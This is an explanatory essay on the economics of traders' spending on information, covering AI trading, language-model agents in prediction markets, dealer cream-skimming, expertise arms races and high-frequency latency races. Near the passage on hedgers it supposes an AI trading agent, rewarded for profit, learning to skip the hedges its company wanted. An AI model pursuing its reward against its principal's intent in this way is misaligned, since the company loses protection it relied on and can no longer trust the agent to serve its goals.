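Dow and colleagues prove that as long as research costs less than that $55, traders research existing assets more than otherwise identical new projects. In Hirshleifer's terms, foreknowledge is more profitable than discovery. An AI trading agent that learned only from its profits would presumably also learn to favor research on existing assets.

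The proof holds everything else equal. Dow and colleagues accept that new projects are probably harder to research and more uncertain, which could shift the result in either direction. They also assume that the manager has no information of their own, so the model probably overstates how much companies depend on traders.

For the same reason, traders do less research when the economy does badly. Companies are then more likely to cancel weak-looking projects, so traders have less to gain from studying them. In the model, a small fall in expected returns can stop research completely and cause a large drop in investment. Companies therefore lose the information just when it would help them tell a few good projects from many bad ones.

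A company can benefit from committing to invest slightly too often. A small move away from the best cutoff costs almost nothing, and the extra research it attracts brings a larger gain. Dow and colleagues mention the merger of Hewlett-Packard and Compaq, in which either company would have owed $675 million if it had caused the deal to fail. A fee like this makes cancelling expensive, which gives traders more reason to study the deal.

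### Do companies learn from prices?

Traders sometimes know things that official sources don't. Dow and colleagues cite a 1984 study by Richard Roll, who found that the prices of citrus futures could improve public weather forecasts. Such information is only foreknowledge, but it can be useful if growers have time to protect their trees.

It is harder to show that companies act on what traders know. Dow and Gorton report that in every country researchers have studied, investment in plant and equipment rises after share prices rise. But this could happen even if managers learn nothing from share prices, because good news they already have can raise both the share price and investment.

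Chen, Goldstein and Jiang (2007), in *Price Informativeness and Investment Sensitivity to Stock Price*, tried to separate these explanations. If managers learn from prices, investment should follow the share price more closely in companies whose prices contain more of traders' private information. They measured this information by how much a share's price moves independently of the market and its industry, and by an estimate of how much trading comes from informed people. Investment followed the price more closely in companies that scored higher on either measure. Both measures are indirect, though, and a share's price can also move independently because of noise, for example.

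*The Source of Information in Prices and Investment-Price Sensitivity* (Edmans, Jayaraman and Schneemeier, 2017) provides a better test, using 27 countries that began to enforce insider-trading laws at different times. Enforcement keeps managers from trading on what they know, so more of the information in prices comes from outsiders. After enforcement began, investment became more sensitive to share prices. We would expect this if managers learn from prices, because they can only learn from information they don't already have. The result makes it less likely that investment and prices are just responding to the same news, but it doesn't measure how much the better decisions were worth.

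Bai, Philippon and Savov (2016), in *Have Financial Markets Become More Informative?*, measured how well share prices predict profits. For each year, they compared companies' market values with their profits several years later, after accounting for current profits and industry. They then calculated the amount of variation in future profits that prices predicted. For large American companies outside finance, this amount has risen since 1960 for profits three to five years ahead. Prices also became better predictors of investment, and investment became a better predictor of profits, which suggests that companies were learning more from the market.

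We can't learn much about AI from the trend, because most of it came before learning agents began trading. The trend also depends on which companies are included. Across all listed companies, the measure fell, apparently because smaller companies that are harder to value joined the market.

### Did automation make trading cheaper?

The evidence is better for the second service, liquidity. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, studied how the New York Stock Exchange automated its price quotes in 2003. Until then, clerks had updated the best available prices by hand. The exchange automated this step in stages, starting with a few stocks in January and reaching the last ones in May. During those months, algorithms could react faster in some stocks than in others for reasons that had little to do with the stocks themselves, so the researchers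 could separate the effect of automation from other changes in the market.

The study measured automation by the dollar volume of trading per electronic message, which falls as algorithms send more orders and cancellations. Among the largest companies, each $100 fall in this measure narrowed the quoted spread by roughly half a basis point. Most of the improvement came from lower adverse selection, since market makers could change outdated quotes before somebody traded against them. The effect was unclear for small companies. Market makers also earned more per trade for a while, so customers didn't receive the whole benefit at once.

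Much of what customers save is a transfer, and the new surplus comes from people who previously found trading too expensive. If the cost of trading falls from 10 cents a share to 6, someone who would gain 8 cents a share starts to trade. Each share traded creates 8 cents of surplus before processing costs, and the trader keeps 2 cents of it. The New York study measured spreads and did not count these new trades, so the social value is probably positive but smaller than customers' total savings.

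Algorithms that make trading cheaper may also make prices less informative. Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, found that when algorithms traded a share more actively, its price contained less of the news in upcoming earnings reports. Fast algorithms can detect an informed trader's orders and move the price before the trader has finished buying, which leaves less profit to pay for the research behind the trade.

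Learning algorithms may not compete as hard as the mostly rule-based ones in these studies, and some learn to trade in ways that make prices less informative.

### Better analysis of the same public records

Suppose one investor visits a supplier and discovers that orders are unexpectedly strong, while another uses AI to find a pattern in reports that anyone can download. Both move the price and can make money, but only the first has added a fact that wasn't already public. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, argues that better AI can make prices contain less of the information that investors gather themselves and more of the information extracted from public data.

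In Shimao's model, all investors have the same public records, and each also has an imperfect private clue about what an asset will pay. The strength of an investor's response to the clue is

**weight of the clue in the forecast ÷ (dislike of risk × remaining uncertainty)**

Better analysis of public records lowers the weight the investor puts on the clue, because it leaves less for the clue to explain. It also reduces the remaining uncertainty, so the investor trades more boldly, which increases the investor's response to the clue. Shimao proves that the first effect is larger when the clue is about the same thing that determines the payoff. The proof covers the point when better AI starts trading, before anyone has retrained.

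Shimao then calculated an example in which 55% of investors become able to analyse three earlier rounds of public data as well as the latest one. Their forecasts improve, but their trading responds about a fifth less to their private clues. *Precision*, which measures how clearly the private information in a price stands out from random trading, falls from 2.47 to 2.26 when the upgraded investors start trading, and to 2.07 after everyone has retrained on the new prices.

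The second drop comes from investors who didn't upgrade. If they alone retrain, precision falls even further, to 1.99. Presumably they can now infer some of the others' analysis from the price, so they rely less on their own clues.

For an observer with limited software, the information in a price has two parts. One is new information, which even the advanced analysis of public records would have missed. The other is shared analysis, which the observer could have done with better software. In the same example, measured in a standard unit of information called nats, they change as follows:

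| Information in the price | Before the upgrade | After upgrade and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| New information | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Shared public analysis | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Total for a limited observer | 0.36 | 0.48 |

An advanced observer gets only what is in the first row, because they have already done the analysis in the second. So the price becomes more useful to one person and less useful to the other.

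A separate simulation with neural networks gave similar results. As more traders used a larger network, the benefit of seeing the price grew by 12.4% for a small network and shrank by 6.8% for a large one. The benefit of upgrading from a small network to a large one fell by 44%. This is close to Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, since traders have less reason to pay for analysis that is already reflected in the price.

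All three training runs moved in the same direction, but that is a small sample, and the "large" network had only 4,260 parameters. Shimao also tried 180 variations of the mathematical example. The main effects appeared in all 147 that reached a usable equilibrium, so they are unlikely to depend on one particular choice of numbers. The other 33 provide no evidence either way.

Shimao also tested part of the idea on 58,807 quarterly observations of American companies from 2018 to 2025. A simple model with 14 inputs and a more flexible one with 54 predicted how far each company's next earnings would differ from analysts' forecasts. Adding the current share price, market value and latest monthly return reduced the simple model's squared error by 0.60% and the flexible model's by 0.14%, though the second improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

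That supports the claim that prices are more useful to people who have analysed less. It doesn't show that AI trading reduces the new information in prices, because the data don't include traders' private clues or any change in their use of AI. The two models also used different data and methods, so the test can't separate the effect of reading more from the effect of analysing better.

An experiment with language models is weaker evidence. Shimao gave GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol anonymous data on 50 company quarters, along with a fictional private estimate of the next earnings surprise. When the data included past share returns, the newer model responded about 6% less to the private estimate than the older one. But adding the returns made both models respond more to the estimate, when better public information should have made them respond less. In an earlier trial, most of the difference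 between the models remained when Shimao replaced the company's own returns with another company's. The result may therefore depend more on how the models react to long tables of numbers than on the information in those tables.

If Shimao's model is right, the effect on society depends on who uses prices to make decisions. A small lender with little capacity for research would learn more from prices. A company's managers are more like the advanced observer because they already know their own accounts. They would lose some of the outside information that makes prices useful to them. Shimao doesn't calculate which effect matters more for total welfare.

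### Can language-model agents pool what they know?

Private clues improve a price only if traders can combine them, so each trader has to infer what the others know from their trades. Whether AI agents can do this is becoming a practical question, since the American brokerage Robinhood announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own agents to their accounts.

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) tested this in 1,772 small prediction markets. Three language-model agents took turns trading a share that paid 1 if the answer to a question was yes and 0 if it was no. The answer depended on three yes-or-no facts. No agent knew all three, but together they always did. An automated market maker was always ready to trade. Under its pricing formula, an agent considering only the current round would do best by moving the price to its own estimate of the probability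 that the answer was yes.

In the easiest version, each agent knows whether one of three facts is true, and the answer is yes if at least two of them are true. In this case, all three are. The first agent knows that its fact is true, so it should move the price to 0.75. The second agent can infer from this price that the first fact is true. Since it knows that its own fact is also true, it should move the price to 1.

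In the hardest version, each of the three agents is missing a different one of the three facts, and the answer is yes only if *exactly* two facts are true. All three are true again, so the correct price is 0. The first two agents can't tell whether two or three facts are true, so each should leave the price at 0.5. The third agent knows that the first two facts are true. If the third fact were false, the second agent would have worked out the answer and moved the price to 1. It didn't, so the third fact must be true, and the third agent should move the price to 0.

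Rational traders would reach the correct price in every version. In the typical market, the agents priced the correct answer at almost 1 in the two easier versions, at 0.73 in the hard version and at 0.5 in the hardest, which is no better than chance. Letting the agents send public messages, trade for more rounds or plan ahead made no detectable difference to average accuracy.

Galanis ran the first markets in January 2026 and another 576 in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the correct price:

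| Version | Four strongest teams, January | Newer models, April |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

In the hardest version, the newer models mostly became more careful. Only 10% of their markets ended confidently wrong, compared with 30% for all the January teams, but 66% ended close to 0.5, up from 38%. The traders lose less money this way, but someone who needs the price to make a decision still learns nothing from one close to 0.5. In experiments, people also rarely manage more than two steps of this kind of reasoning. Stronger models have come out since April, so the models' limit may already be higher.

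The agents received their clues for free, so the experiment can't show whether they would pay to discover something new. But it allows a rough comparison of profit with information. The three agents' total profit depends only on the starting price, the final price and the correct answer, and it is higher when the final price is more accurate. Any other profit an agent makes comes from another agent.

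Galanis found that an agent's profit rose by about £14 for each point it gained on a general index of model ability, and fell by about £11 for each point that the group's average rose. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that an agent that improves by one point while the other two stay the same earns about £10 more. About £7 of this comes out of the other two agents' profits, and about £3 comes from making the price more accurate.

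## Whether traders spend too much or too little on information

Hirshleifer's corn economy suggests that traders spend too much on information, because they will pay for early news that is worthless to society. Work on share prices and investment suggests that they may spend too little, because a trader whose research stops a bad project often earns nothing from it. Both problems can exist in the same market, and whether traders spend too much or too little overall depends on whether the last dollar they spend on information brings society less or more than a dollar of benefit.

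Traders keep paying for research until another dollar of it would earn them only a dollar. They spend too little if that last dollar of research is worth more than a dollar to society, and too much if it is worth less because part of their return is a transfer from other people. Traders can therefore spend too much on research even when it is useful overall. For example, the first analyst to study a company may discover a fraud, while the fiftieth mostly learns what the others already know.

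### Trading too little or too much on private information

Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026), in *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices*, put two opposing forces into one model. Many small traders can buy an asset that will turn out to be worth θ per unit. A trader who buys *x* units at price *p* earns

**(θ − p)x − λx²/2**

The last term is the cost of holding a large position, and λ sets how quickly it grows. Suppliers sell more when the price is higher, and random changes in supply partly hide what traders know, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. Information is useful here because it helps the asset move from suppliers to traders when the traders have more use for it, and no company manager learns from the price.

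Before trading, each trader pays for a private estimate of θ. The estimate's error combines the trader's own error with an error common to all traders, which arises because they rely on common sources. Spending more reduces both. Each trader then submits a *price schedule*, which states how much they will buy at every possible price, like a set of limit orders. A schedule lets traders treat the price as evidence, since a high price suggests that others have good news.

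When traders act strongly on their private estimates, the price reveals more of what they know, and everyone else can trade better. Nobody pays them for this benefit, so they use their own information too little. Pavan and colleagues call this the *learning externality*.

Traders use their own information too much because of a *pecuniary externality*, an effect on other people through the price. Errors in their orders move the price, which changes how much of the asset other people hold. The payments are only transfers, but the asset is misallocated. This happens even if the errors are independent and average out. When all traders get good news and bid more, the price rises and cancels part of their extra buying. The higher price doesn't cancel the individual errors, so traders who were too optimistic still end up with too much of the asset and others with too little.

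The slope of traders' demand schedules shows which effect is larger. A higher price discourages buying because the asset costs more, but it also encourages buying because it is a sign that the asset may be worth more. If traders buy less as the price rises, the pecuniary externality dominates and they react too strongly to their own estimates. If they buy more, the learning externality dominates and they react too weakly.

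The table gives two examples calculated from the model's formulas. In both, errors are independent, λ is 1, and each estimate is as precise as what everyone knew beforehand. They differ only in how much random supply hides the traders' information.

| | Noisy supply | Steady supply |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the supply shock | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Change in purchases when the price rises by 1 | −0.33 | +0.33 |
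| Change in purchases when a trader's own estimate rises by 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| The change that would be best for society | 0.35 | 0.28 |

In most markets, traders buy less when the price is higher, so overreaction is probably the more common problem. But the paper is theoretical and doesn't measure the slope of demand in any real market.

### Shared errors and the limits of taxes

If the quality of traders' information were fixed, a government could correct their trading with a tax. The tax rate should rise with the size of the position when traders overreact and fall with it when they underreact.

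But traders also choose how much to spend on information. Pavan and colleagues prove that, except in special cases, no tax or subsidy that depends only on the price and a trader's own trades can correct both this choice and the trades themselves. Essentially only one such scheme leads to the right trades, so it can't also be adjusted to correct spending on information. Under that scheme, traders still spend too much on information if their schedules should slope down, and too little if they should slope up.

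This result depends on traders sharing some of their errors. If all errors are independent, they cancel out in the total amount traded. Better information then only stops individual traders from buying too much or too little, and they bear the losses from those mistakes themselves. So once they trade correctly, they also spend the right amount on information. When errors are shared, better information also changes the total amount traded, so its private and social benefits no longer match.

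Shared errors also limit how much traders can know collectively. If 100 traders make independent errors of about $10 each, their average estimate is off by about $1. But if half the variance in their errors is shared, the average is off by about $7, and adding more traders hardly helps.

A thousand AI trading agents that share a language model or data service could therefore add much less information to a price than a thousand independent analysts. A firm with a different model could profit from the others' shared mistakes, so firms have some reason to use different models. The traders in Pavan and colleagues' analysis can't make that choice, so the analysis doesn't show how far this incentive would solve the problem.

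The government can get around the impossibility result in two ways. If it can verify what traders spend on information, it can tax or subsidise that spending as well as taxing trades. Otherwise, it can make each trader's tax rate depend on the total that everyone buys. Traders don't know this total in advance, so research also helps them predict their tax, and the government can adjust how much that prediction is worth.

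Both schemes require the government to know a lot about the market, including how much of the traders' error is shared. They would increase total welfare, but either the traders or the suppliers could end up worse off. A flat tax on the value of each trade is much simpler, but in this model the best rate is zero. The tax changes how traders respond to the price, and that response was already right given how they used their information. It doesn't change how strongly they act on their own estimates.

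### Expertise that rivals cancel out

Traders can also overspend on expertise because it improves their bargaining position. Glode, Green and Lowery (2012), in *Financial Expertise as an Arms Race*, assume that expertise has no social value and show why firms would still pay for it.

Suppose a bond will be worth either $90 or $110, with equal odds. The buyer has a client who needs it, so it is worth $8 more to the buyer than to the seller. The buyer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If neither side has any expertise, the buyer offers $100, the seller accepts, and the buyer keeps the whole $8.

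Now suppose the seller has experts who identify the right value 60% of the time. After a good report, the bond is worth 0.6 × $110 + 0.4 × $90 = $102 to the seller, who would refuse $100. If the buyer offered $98, the seller would accept only after a bad report, and the buyer would gain $4 on average. The buyer does better to offer $102, which the seller always accepts, and gain $6. The experts earn the seller $2 a bond on average, even though the seller accepts $102 whatever they report. They do so only because the seller could refuse a lower offer after a good report.

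At 70% accuracy, the buyer has to offer $104, and the two sides split the $8 equally. If the experts were any better, the buyer would switch to the low offer, half of the sales would fail, and the seller would gain nothing. The most expertise a firm wants, measured as accuracy above 50%, is therefore

**half the gains from trade ÷ (high value − low value)**

which is $4/$20 = 0.2 in this example. If expertise is cheap enough, every firm buys this much. A firm that is equally likely to be the buyer or the seller then gains $4 per trade, exactly what it would gain if nobody had experts. But if it fired its own experts while its rivals kept theirs, it would gain only $2.

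Spending on expertise can also do damage in a crisis. Suppose the gap between the two possible values doubles to $40, and firms can't quickly change how much expertise they have. After a good report, the seller now wants $108, which is all the bond is worth to the buyer on average. The buyer makes a low offer instead, and half of the trades fail. Firms still choose this much expertise if such periods are rare enough, which in this example means less than a third of the time if expertise costs almost nothing.

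### Dealers who take the best assets

Experts can also profit by choosing the best assets and leaving the rest to everyone else. In *Cream skimming in financial markets*, Bolton, Santos and Scheinkman (2015) model dealers who learn to recognise good assets and buy them privately, while less informed investors buy the remaining assets on a public exchange.

In a hypothetical market of 100 loans, half are worth $120 and half $80, and the sellers don't know which kind they have. Without dealers, every loan sells for $100. If 20 dealers each buy one good loan, only 30 of the remaining 80 are good, and the exchange price falls to $95. With equal bargaining power, a dealer and a seller agree on $107.50, halfway between $95 and $120, so each dealer gains $12.50.

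The loans are worth $10,000 in total with or without dealers, so the dealers' combined $250 comes entirely from the sellers. Whatever the dealers spent on their training is a loss to society.

New dealers increase one another's profits here, whereas new competitors in most industries reduce everyone's profits. Each good loan that leaves the exchange lowers the price there, so other sellers have a worse alternative and dealers can pay them less. A dealer who came alone would have paid about $110 and gained only $10.

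Dealers can be useful if sellers are able to improve their loans, because paying more for good loans gives sellers a reason to improve them. There can be too many dealers when quality is expensive to improve. Most loans are then bad and the exchange price is low, so dealers earn a lot while doing little for quality. There can be too few when quality is cheap to improve, because dealers would have a large effect on it, but most loans are already good and picking out the best earns little profit. Bolton and colleagues therefore see high dealer profits as a sign that there are too many dealers.

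### How much of the last dollar is social value?

Kurlat (2016) tried to measure the gap between the private and social value of expertise in *The Social Value of Financial Expertise*. In his model, people own good or bad assets and know which they have, and banks pay for the expertise to reject bad ones. Banks still accept some bad assets, so they pay less for every asset, and some owners of good assets don't sell. More expertise raises the price, so some of these owners sell, which creates new surplus.

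Kurlat's ratio *r* is the social value of a little more expertise divided by its private value:

**r = η × (1 − (1 − f)/α)**

Here α is the present value buyers get back for each dollar they invest, *f* is the fraction of traded assets that turn out to be bad, and η is the percentage increase in good assets traded when buyers have 1% more money to invest. If *r* is below 1, the last dollar spent on expertise is worth less than a dollar to society.

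Kurlat estimated the ratio for underwriters of *junk bonds* (bonds issued by companies with low credit ratings) and for venture capital funds, which invest in young companies.

| | Junk bonds | Venture capital |
|---|---|---|
| Value received per dollar invested (α) | 1.046 | 1.26 |
| Fraction of bad assets (*f*) | 0.09 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Response of good assets traded (η) | 1.13 | 0.89–1.14 |
| **Social value per dollar of private value (*r*)** | **0.15** | **0.64–0.83** |

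For junk bonds, (1 − 0.09)/1.046 is 0.87, so sellers of good bonds receive 87% of what those bonds are worth. For a company that only just decides to sell, the sale creates a surplus equal to the remaining 13%. Multiplying by η accounts for how many more such sales happen. Kurlat estimates this from an inflow of money because money and expertise both increase demand for good assets.

It is hard to find a change in available money that is unrelated to asset quality. Kurlat used the 1990 bankruptcy of Drexel Burnham Lambert, an investment bank with more than 40% of the junk bond market. The economy was in recession at the time, which could bias the result in either direction. Using different years around the bankruptcy gave values from 0.09 to 0.26.

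Later versions gave similar results. Kurlat (2017) reported 0.18 for junk bonds and 0.73 for venture capital, and the journal version, Kurlat (2019), reported 0.16 for junk bonds. This is reassuring about the data, but all the versions use the same theory, in which experts err by accepting bad assets. If experts instead err by rejecting good ones, the ratio can be above or below 1, as Kurlat shows in an online appendix, and there is no obvious way to measure it.

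The ratio also doesn't measure how far spending is from its best level, because that depends on how quickly the cost of expertise rises. It covers only the skill of telling good assets from bad. The estimates make overspending on that skill plausible, but we can't use them to work out the ratio for an AI agent that trades shares on an exchange.

### Does it matter who does the research?

Regulators often treat *hedgers*, who trade to reduce a risk they already have, more leniently than speculators. In *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*, Olivier (2026) asks whether this makes sense when hedgers also do research and speculate. In the paper's model, as in Dow and colleagues', a company's manager learns from trading, so research can have real value.

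Suppose a pension fund gets $3 worth of protection from owning a share that is worth $100 on average. If the market maker charges $101, the fund can buy without any research and gain $2. If the market maker suspects that the fund has done research, it might charge $104. Buying without research would then lose $1, so the fund has a reason to do the research and buy only after good news. The fund may therefore do research only because the market maker expects it to, and the same market can settle into a pattern with research or one without it.

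A hedger who finds bad news and doesn't buy gives up the $3 of protection, while a speculator who stays out gives up no such benefit. Olivier finds that welfare is usually higher when speculators do the research, which is nearly the opposite of what lenient rules for hedgers assume. The exception is a market with very few speculators, where informed hedgers may produce much more information. Olivier suggests commodity markets before 2004 as a plausible example.

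So the trader's type matters, but it doesn't by itself determine whether there is too much research. Speculators can also do too little research, especially when a company's manager is very uncertain about an investment and few trades come from hedgers. Olivier shows that the company can then benefit from paying a market maker to narrow the spread, because this makes research more profitable for speculators.

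The same reasoning suggests a risk with AI trading agents. A company might use one to hedge its costs but reward it for trading profit. The agent could then learn to skip hedges it expected to lose money, and the company would lose protection it wanted.

### What cheaper analysis does to total spending

When AI makes each piece of analysis cheaper, traders may buy so much more of it that their total spending rises. The earlier example of a share worth either $99 or $101, in which informed customers end up only breaking even, shows how this can go both ways:

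| Cost of research per share traded | Customers who are informed | Total research spending, averaged over all shares traded | Loss per share for each noise trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 cents | 10% | 9 cents | 10 cents |
| 60 cents | 40% | 24 cents | 40 cents |
| 30 cents | 70% | 21 cents | 70 cents |
| 10 cents | 90% | 9 cents | 90 cents |

Spending rises at first because many more customers do research, then falls because each additional informed customer leaves less profit for the others. The spread widens throughout. The table assumes that noise traders keep trading whatever it costs them, but in reality many would leave. Cheap analysis can therefore save resources and still reduce social value by driving away people who would benefit from trading.

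The case for an arms race is stronger in private markets. Bolton and colleagues prove that cheaper information brings in more dealers, and that existing dealers earn more as long as their own costs fall at least as much as those of newcomers. In the loan example, suppose training costs 62.5 cents for the first dealer and 62.5 cents more for each dealer after that, reaching $12.50 for the twentieth. If all these costs fall by a third, the number of dealers doubles to 40. Each dealer's profit before training costs rises to $16.67, and total spending on training rises from about $130 to about $340 without making the loans any better.

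Bolton and colleagues suggest this could help explain why pay in parts of finance grew as computers became cheaper. Kurlat cites estimates that finance grew from about 5% of American GDP in 1980 to about 8% in recent years. Both trends are consistent with an arms race, but much else changed over those decades, and finance does much more than gather information.

Glode and colleagues' model gives a reason to expect the opposite. Once firms have as much expertise as they want, they don't buy more when its cost halves, because even better experts would scare away buyers, so their spending halves too. In Shimao's simulations, the return on upgrading to a larger network also fell as more traders upgraded.

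Spending on information seems to depend on how one trader's research affects the next trader's profit. On an exchange, informed trading moves the price and usually leaves less profit for others, so spending should eventually fall as analysis gets cheaper. In private deals, informed trading can leave more profit for others, because each good asset a dealer buys weakens the bargaining position of the remaining sellers. If only the fastest trader profits, cheaper technology may not reduce spending, because each firm still has to beat the others.

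## Races to trade first

Some news takes no skill to find or understand. When the price of one asset jumps, for example, everyone with a data feed sees it and knows which other prices will follow. *Latency arbitrage* is profiting from such public news by trading before others can update their quotes. Firms that pursue it spend their money mostly on reacting faster than their rivals.

### How a quote becomes stale

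Futures on the S&P 500 trade in Chicago, and a fund that holds the same 500 companies trades in and around New York. Suppose a market maker bids $99.99 for the fund's shares and offers them at $100.01. If the futures price then jumps by 0.1%, the fund's shares are worth about $100.10. The offer at $100.01 is now *stale*, and whoever accepts it gains about 9 cents a share.

The market maker sees the jump too and sends a message to cancel its offer. At the same moment, several other fast firms send orders to buy at the stale price. Traders call this *sniping*. The exchange processes messages one at a time in the order they arrive, so the market maker avoids the trade only if its message arrives first. If five firms are trying to buy, the market maker loses five races out of six even if it is exactly as fast as they are.

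Unlike in the earlier examples of adverse selection, the market maker here knows as much as the firm that beats it. It still has to widen the spread to cover the loss, so investors who aren't in the race pay more to trade.

### Who pays for the race

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, turned this into a model. In a simplified version where all price jumps are the same size, it comes down to one line:

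**λ_invest × s/2 = λ_jump × (J − s/2) × q = N × c**

Here λ_invest is the number of investor orders per minute (multiplied by the order size *q*), *s* is the spread, λ_jump is the number of price jumps per minute, and *J* is the size of a jump. *N* is the number of fast firms, and *c* is what each spends per minute on speed.

 So λ_invest counts shares, and *q* is also the number of shares that a stale quote puts at risk.

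Suppose investors send nine orders a minute for 100 shares each, so λ_invest is 900. The price jumps by 10 cents once a minute, and speed costs each firm $1.50 a minute. The line balances when half the spread is 1 cent. Investors then pay $9 a minute in spreads, each race is worth 9 cents on 100 shares, also $9, and there is room for six fast firms. One of them makes the market and five snipe:

| Dollars per minute | Market maker | Each sniper |
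|---|---|---|
| Income from investors | 9.00 | 0 |
| Average result of races | −7.50 | 1.50 |
| Cost of speed | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| **Private gain** | **0** | **0** |

Two conditions produce this result. Market making must be as profitable as sniping, or firms would switch from one to the other. Firms also keep entering until the average prize just covers the cost of speed. In the full model, jumps vary in size, and only those larger than half the spread start a race.

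Nobody in the table makes a profit, yet investors pay $9 a minute, all of which is spent on cables, computers and programmers. The market maker provides liquidity, but in this model it has no other costs and would provide the same liquidity for free if nobody could snipe its quotes.

### Faster races for the same prize

A new competitor takes a share of the prize but doesn't change its size, because the spread depends on how often investors trade and how often prices jump. If the cost of speed halves to 75 cents, twelve firms race instead of six, and they still spend $9 in total. If the original six firms all buy a faster cable, each still wins one race in six.

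Budish and colleagues tested this on the futures and the fund that track the S&P 500. The two prices move almost perfectly together over a minute but are nearly uncorrelated over a millisecond, because one has moved and the other hasn't yet. Between 2005 and 2011, the median time a trader had to profit from the difference fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, while the median profit hardly changed, at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. They estimated the total available profit at roughly $75 million a year for this one pair.

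Spread Networks spent around $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York that cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links overtook it within a few years.

### Counting races in London

For a long time nobody knew how much all such races were worth together. Ordinary market data record trades and quotes, so they show who won a race but not whether anyone else tried. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) instead used the messages that firms send to the exchange, including the ones that fail. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to get this data from the London Stock Exchange. It contains 2.2 billion messages about the 350 largest listed companies, over 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

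Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market. At least one had to be trying to trade, while the others could be trying to trade or to cancel an order. Some attempts had to succeed and others had to fail. The messages had to arrive so close together that the second sender couldn't have been reacting to the first. They set this limit at the time the exchange took to answer the first message plus 29 microseconds (millionths of a second), the fastest reaction they saw from a trader. The total was usually around 200 microseconds, and they capped it at 500.

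By this definition, the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Coincidence can explain few of these, since relevant messages arriving at random would land within 200 microseconds of each other between one and two times a day. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first but was delayed in a slower part of the exchange's computer system.

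Races took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day for an average FTSE 100 share but accounted for 22% of its trading volume. The average race was worth only about £2, based on the price ten seconds later, and the winner lost money in about a fifth of races.

Those small sums come to 0.42 basis points of everything traded, or £42 per £1 million. As a share of trading outside races only, which is closer to the theory's tax on investors, they come to 0.53 basis points. Someone who buys £10,000 of shares therefore pays about 50p. But investors in this market paid an average spread of only about 3 basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues calculate that liquidity would be 17% cheaper without these races.

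They estimate that total race profits are about £60 million a year for British shares and $5 billion a year for shares worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how long a race can last. The worldwide figure is extrapolated from nine weeks of trading on one exchange. It assumes that race profits are related to trading volume and volatility in much the same way everywhere. That relationship held well from day to day in London but could fail in markets with different rules. The estimate also excludes futures, bonds, currencies and options, where similar races happen.

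The $5 billion is the prize, and the waste could be smaller. In the model, the two are equal because anyone can enter. But in London, six firms won 82% of the races, which suggests that entry is hard and that the winners keep some of the money as profit. That profit is a transfer from investors, and only what the firms spend on speed is a loss to society.

### Do fast traders give something back?

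Defenders of high-speed trading reply that the same firms supply much of the market's liquidity. That is true of some of them. Aquilina and colleagues divided the six fastest firms by what they did in races:

| | Share of volume taken in races | Share of volume provided in races |
|---|---|---|
| Four fast firms that mostly snipe | 57% | 11% |
| Two fast firms that do both | 22% | 31% |
| Everyone else | 21% | 58% |

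In the most common race trade, one of the four snipers traded against a quote from someone outside the top six. Even the fastest firms lost money on average when they supplied liquidity in races, while supplying it at other times earned a little. So races are costly for anyone who posts quotes, including firms that also snipe.

Automation made trading cheaper, as the New York quote experiment showed. But Aquilina and colleagues point out that most of the fall in trading costs came by the mid-2000s, when firms still measured the race in milliseconds. Computers may therefore have improved markets a lot even if the last few microseconds of speed improved nothing.

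The winner of a London race beat the first loser by only 79 microseconds on average, which is too short to change any investment decision. This weakens another reply, that somebody has to correct stale prices and doing it sooner is better.

 

Speed is more likely to be useful when it helps a trader find someone to trade with. For example, an options market maker can charge a narrower spread if it can quickly buy or sell the underlying shares to cover its risk, because good prices for those shares may last only a moment.

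Investment in speed may also have levelled off, since no message can travel faster than light. The public evidence is thin. In 2021 Aquilina and colleagues described firms that measured time in nanoseconds and a new plan for dedicated satellite links between continents, which suggests the race was still going on. But even if spending stopped growing, the problem could remain. In the model, firms together spend as much as the prize is worth, and the prize grows only with trading and volatility. The prize was higher in 2020, at an estimated $7 billion, because the pandemic raised both.

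Some investors seem to be leaving the continuous market. Chen and colleagues cite figures from Euronext Amsterdam on trading in large companies by investors other than proprietary firms. The continuous order book's share of this trading fell from 65% in 2020 to under 45% in 2025, as trading moved to the auction at the end of the day. Investors may be avoiding fast traders, or the shift may come from index funds, which need the closing price anyway.

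### Buying speed because others have it

In the Budish model, speed serves no useful purpose. Biais, Foucault and Moinas (2011), in *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading*, add a benefit and still find that institutions buy too much speed. In their model, an institution that pays for speed sees the news before slow institutions do and always finds a trading partner, while a slow institution finds one with probability ρ. Institutions have their own reasons to trade, such as tax rules or a need to hedge risk, and a trade that fits those reasons is worth δ to them. News moves the asset's value up or down by ε.

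Take one of their examples, in which δ is 0.9, ε is 1, ρ is 0.9 and speed costs 2. An institution that trades in ten markets faces these results:

| | If it stays slow | If it buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else is fast | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Everybody else is fast | 0 | 2.5 |

When nobody is fast, an institution finds a trade 90% of the time and gains 0.9 from each, so speed isn't quite worth the money. When everybody else is fast, prices move so far against slow institutions that they do better not to trade. The fast ones trade only when the news and their own needs point the same way, which is half the time, and they earn 4.5 before paying for speed. So either everyone stays slow and earns 8.1, or everyone pays for speed and earns 2.5. In both cases, no institution would gain by switching alone.

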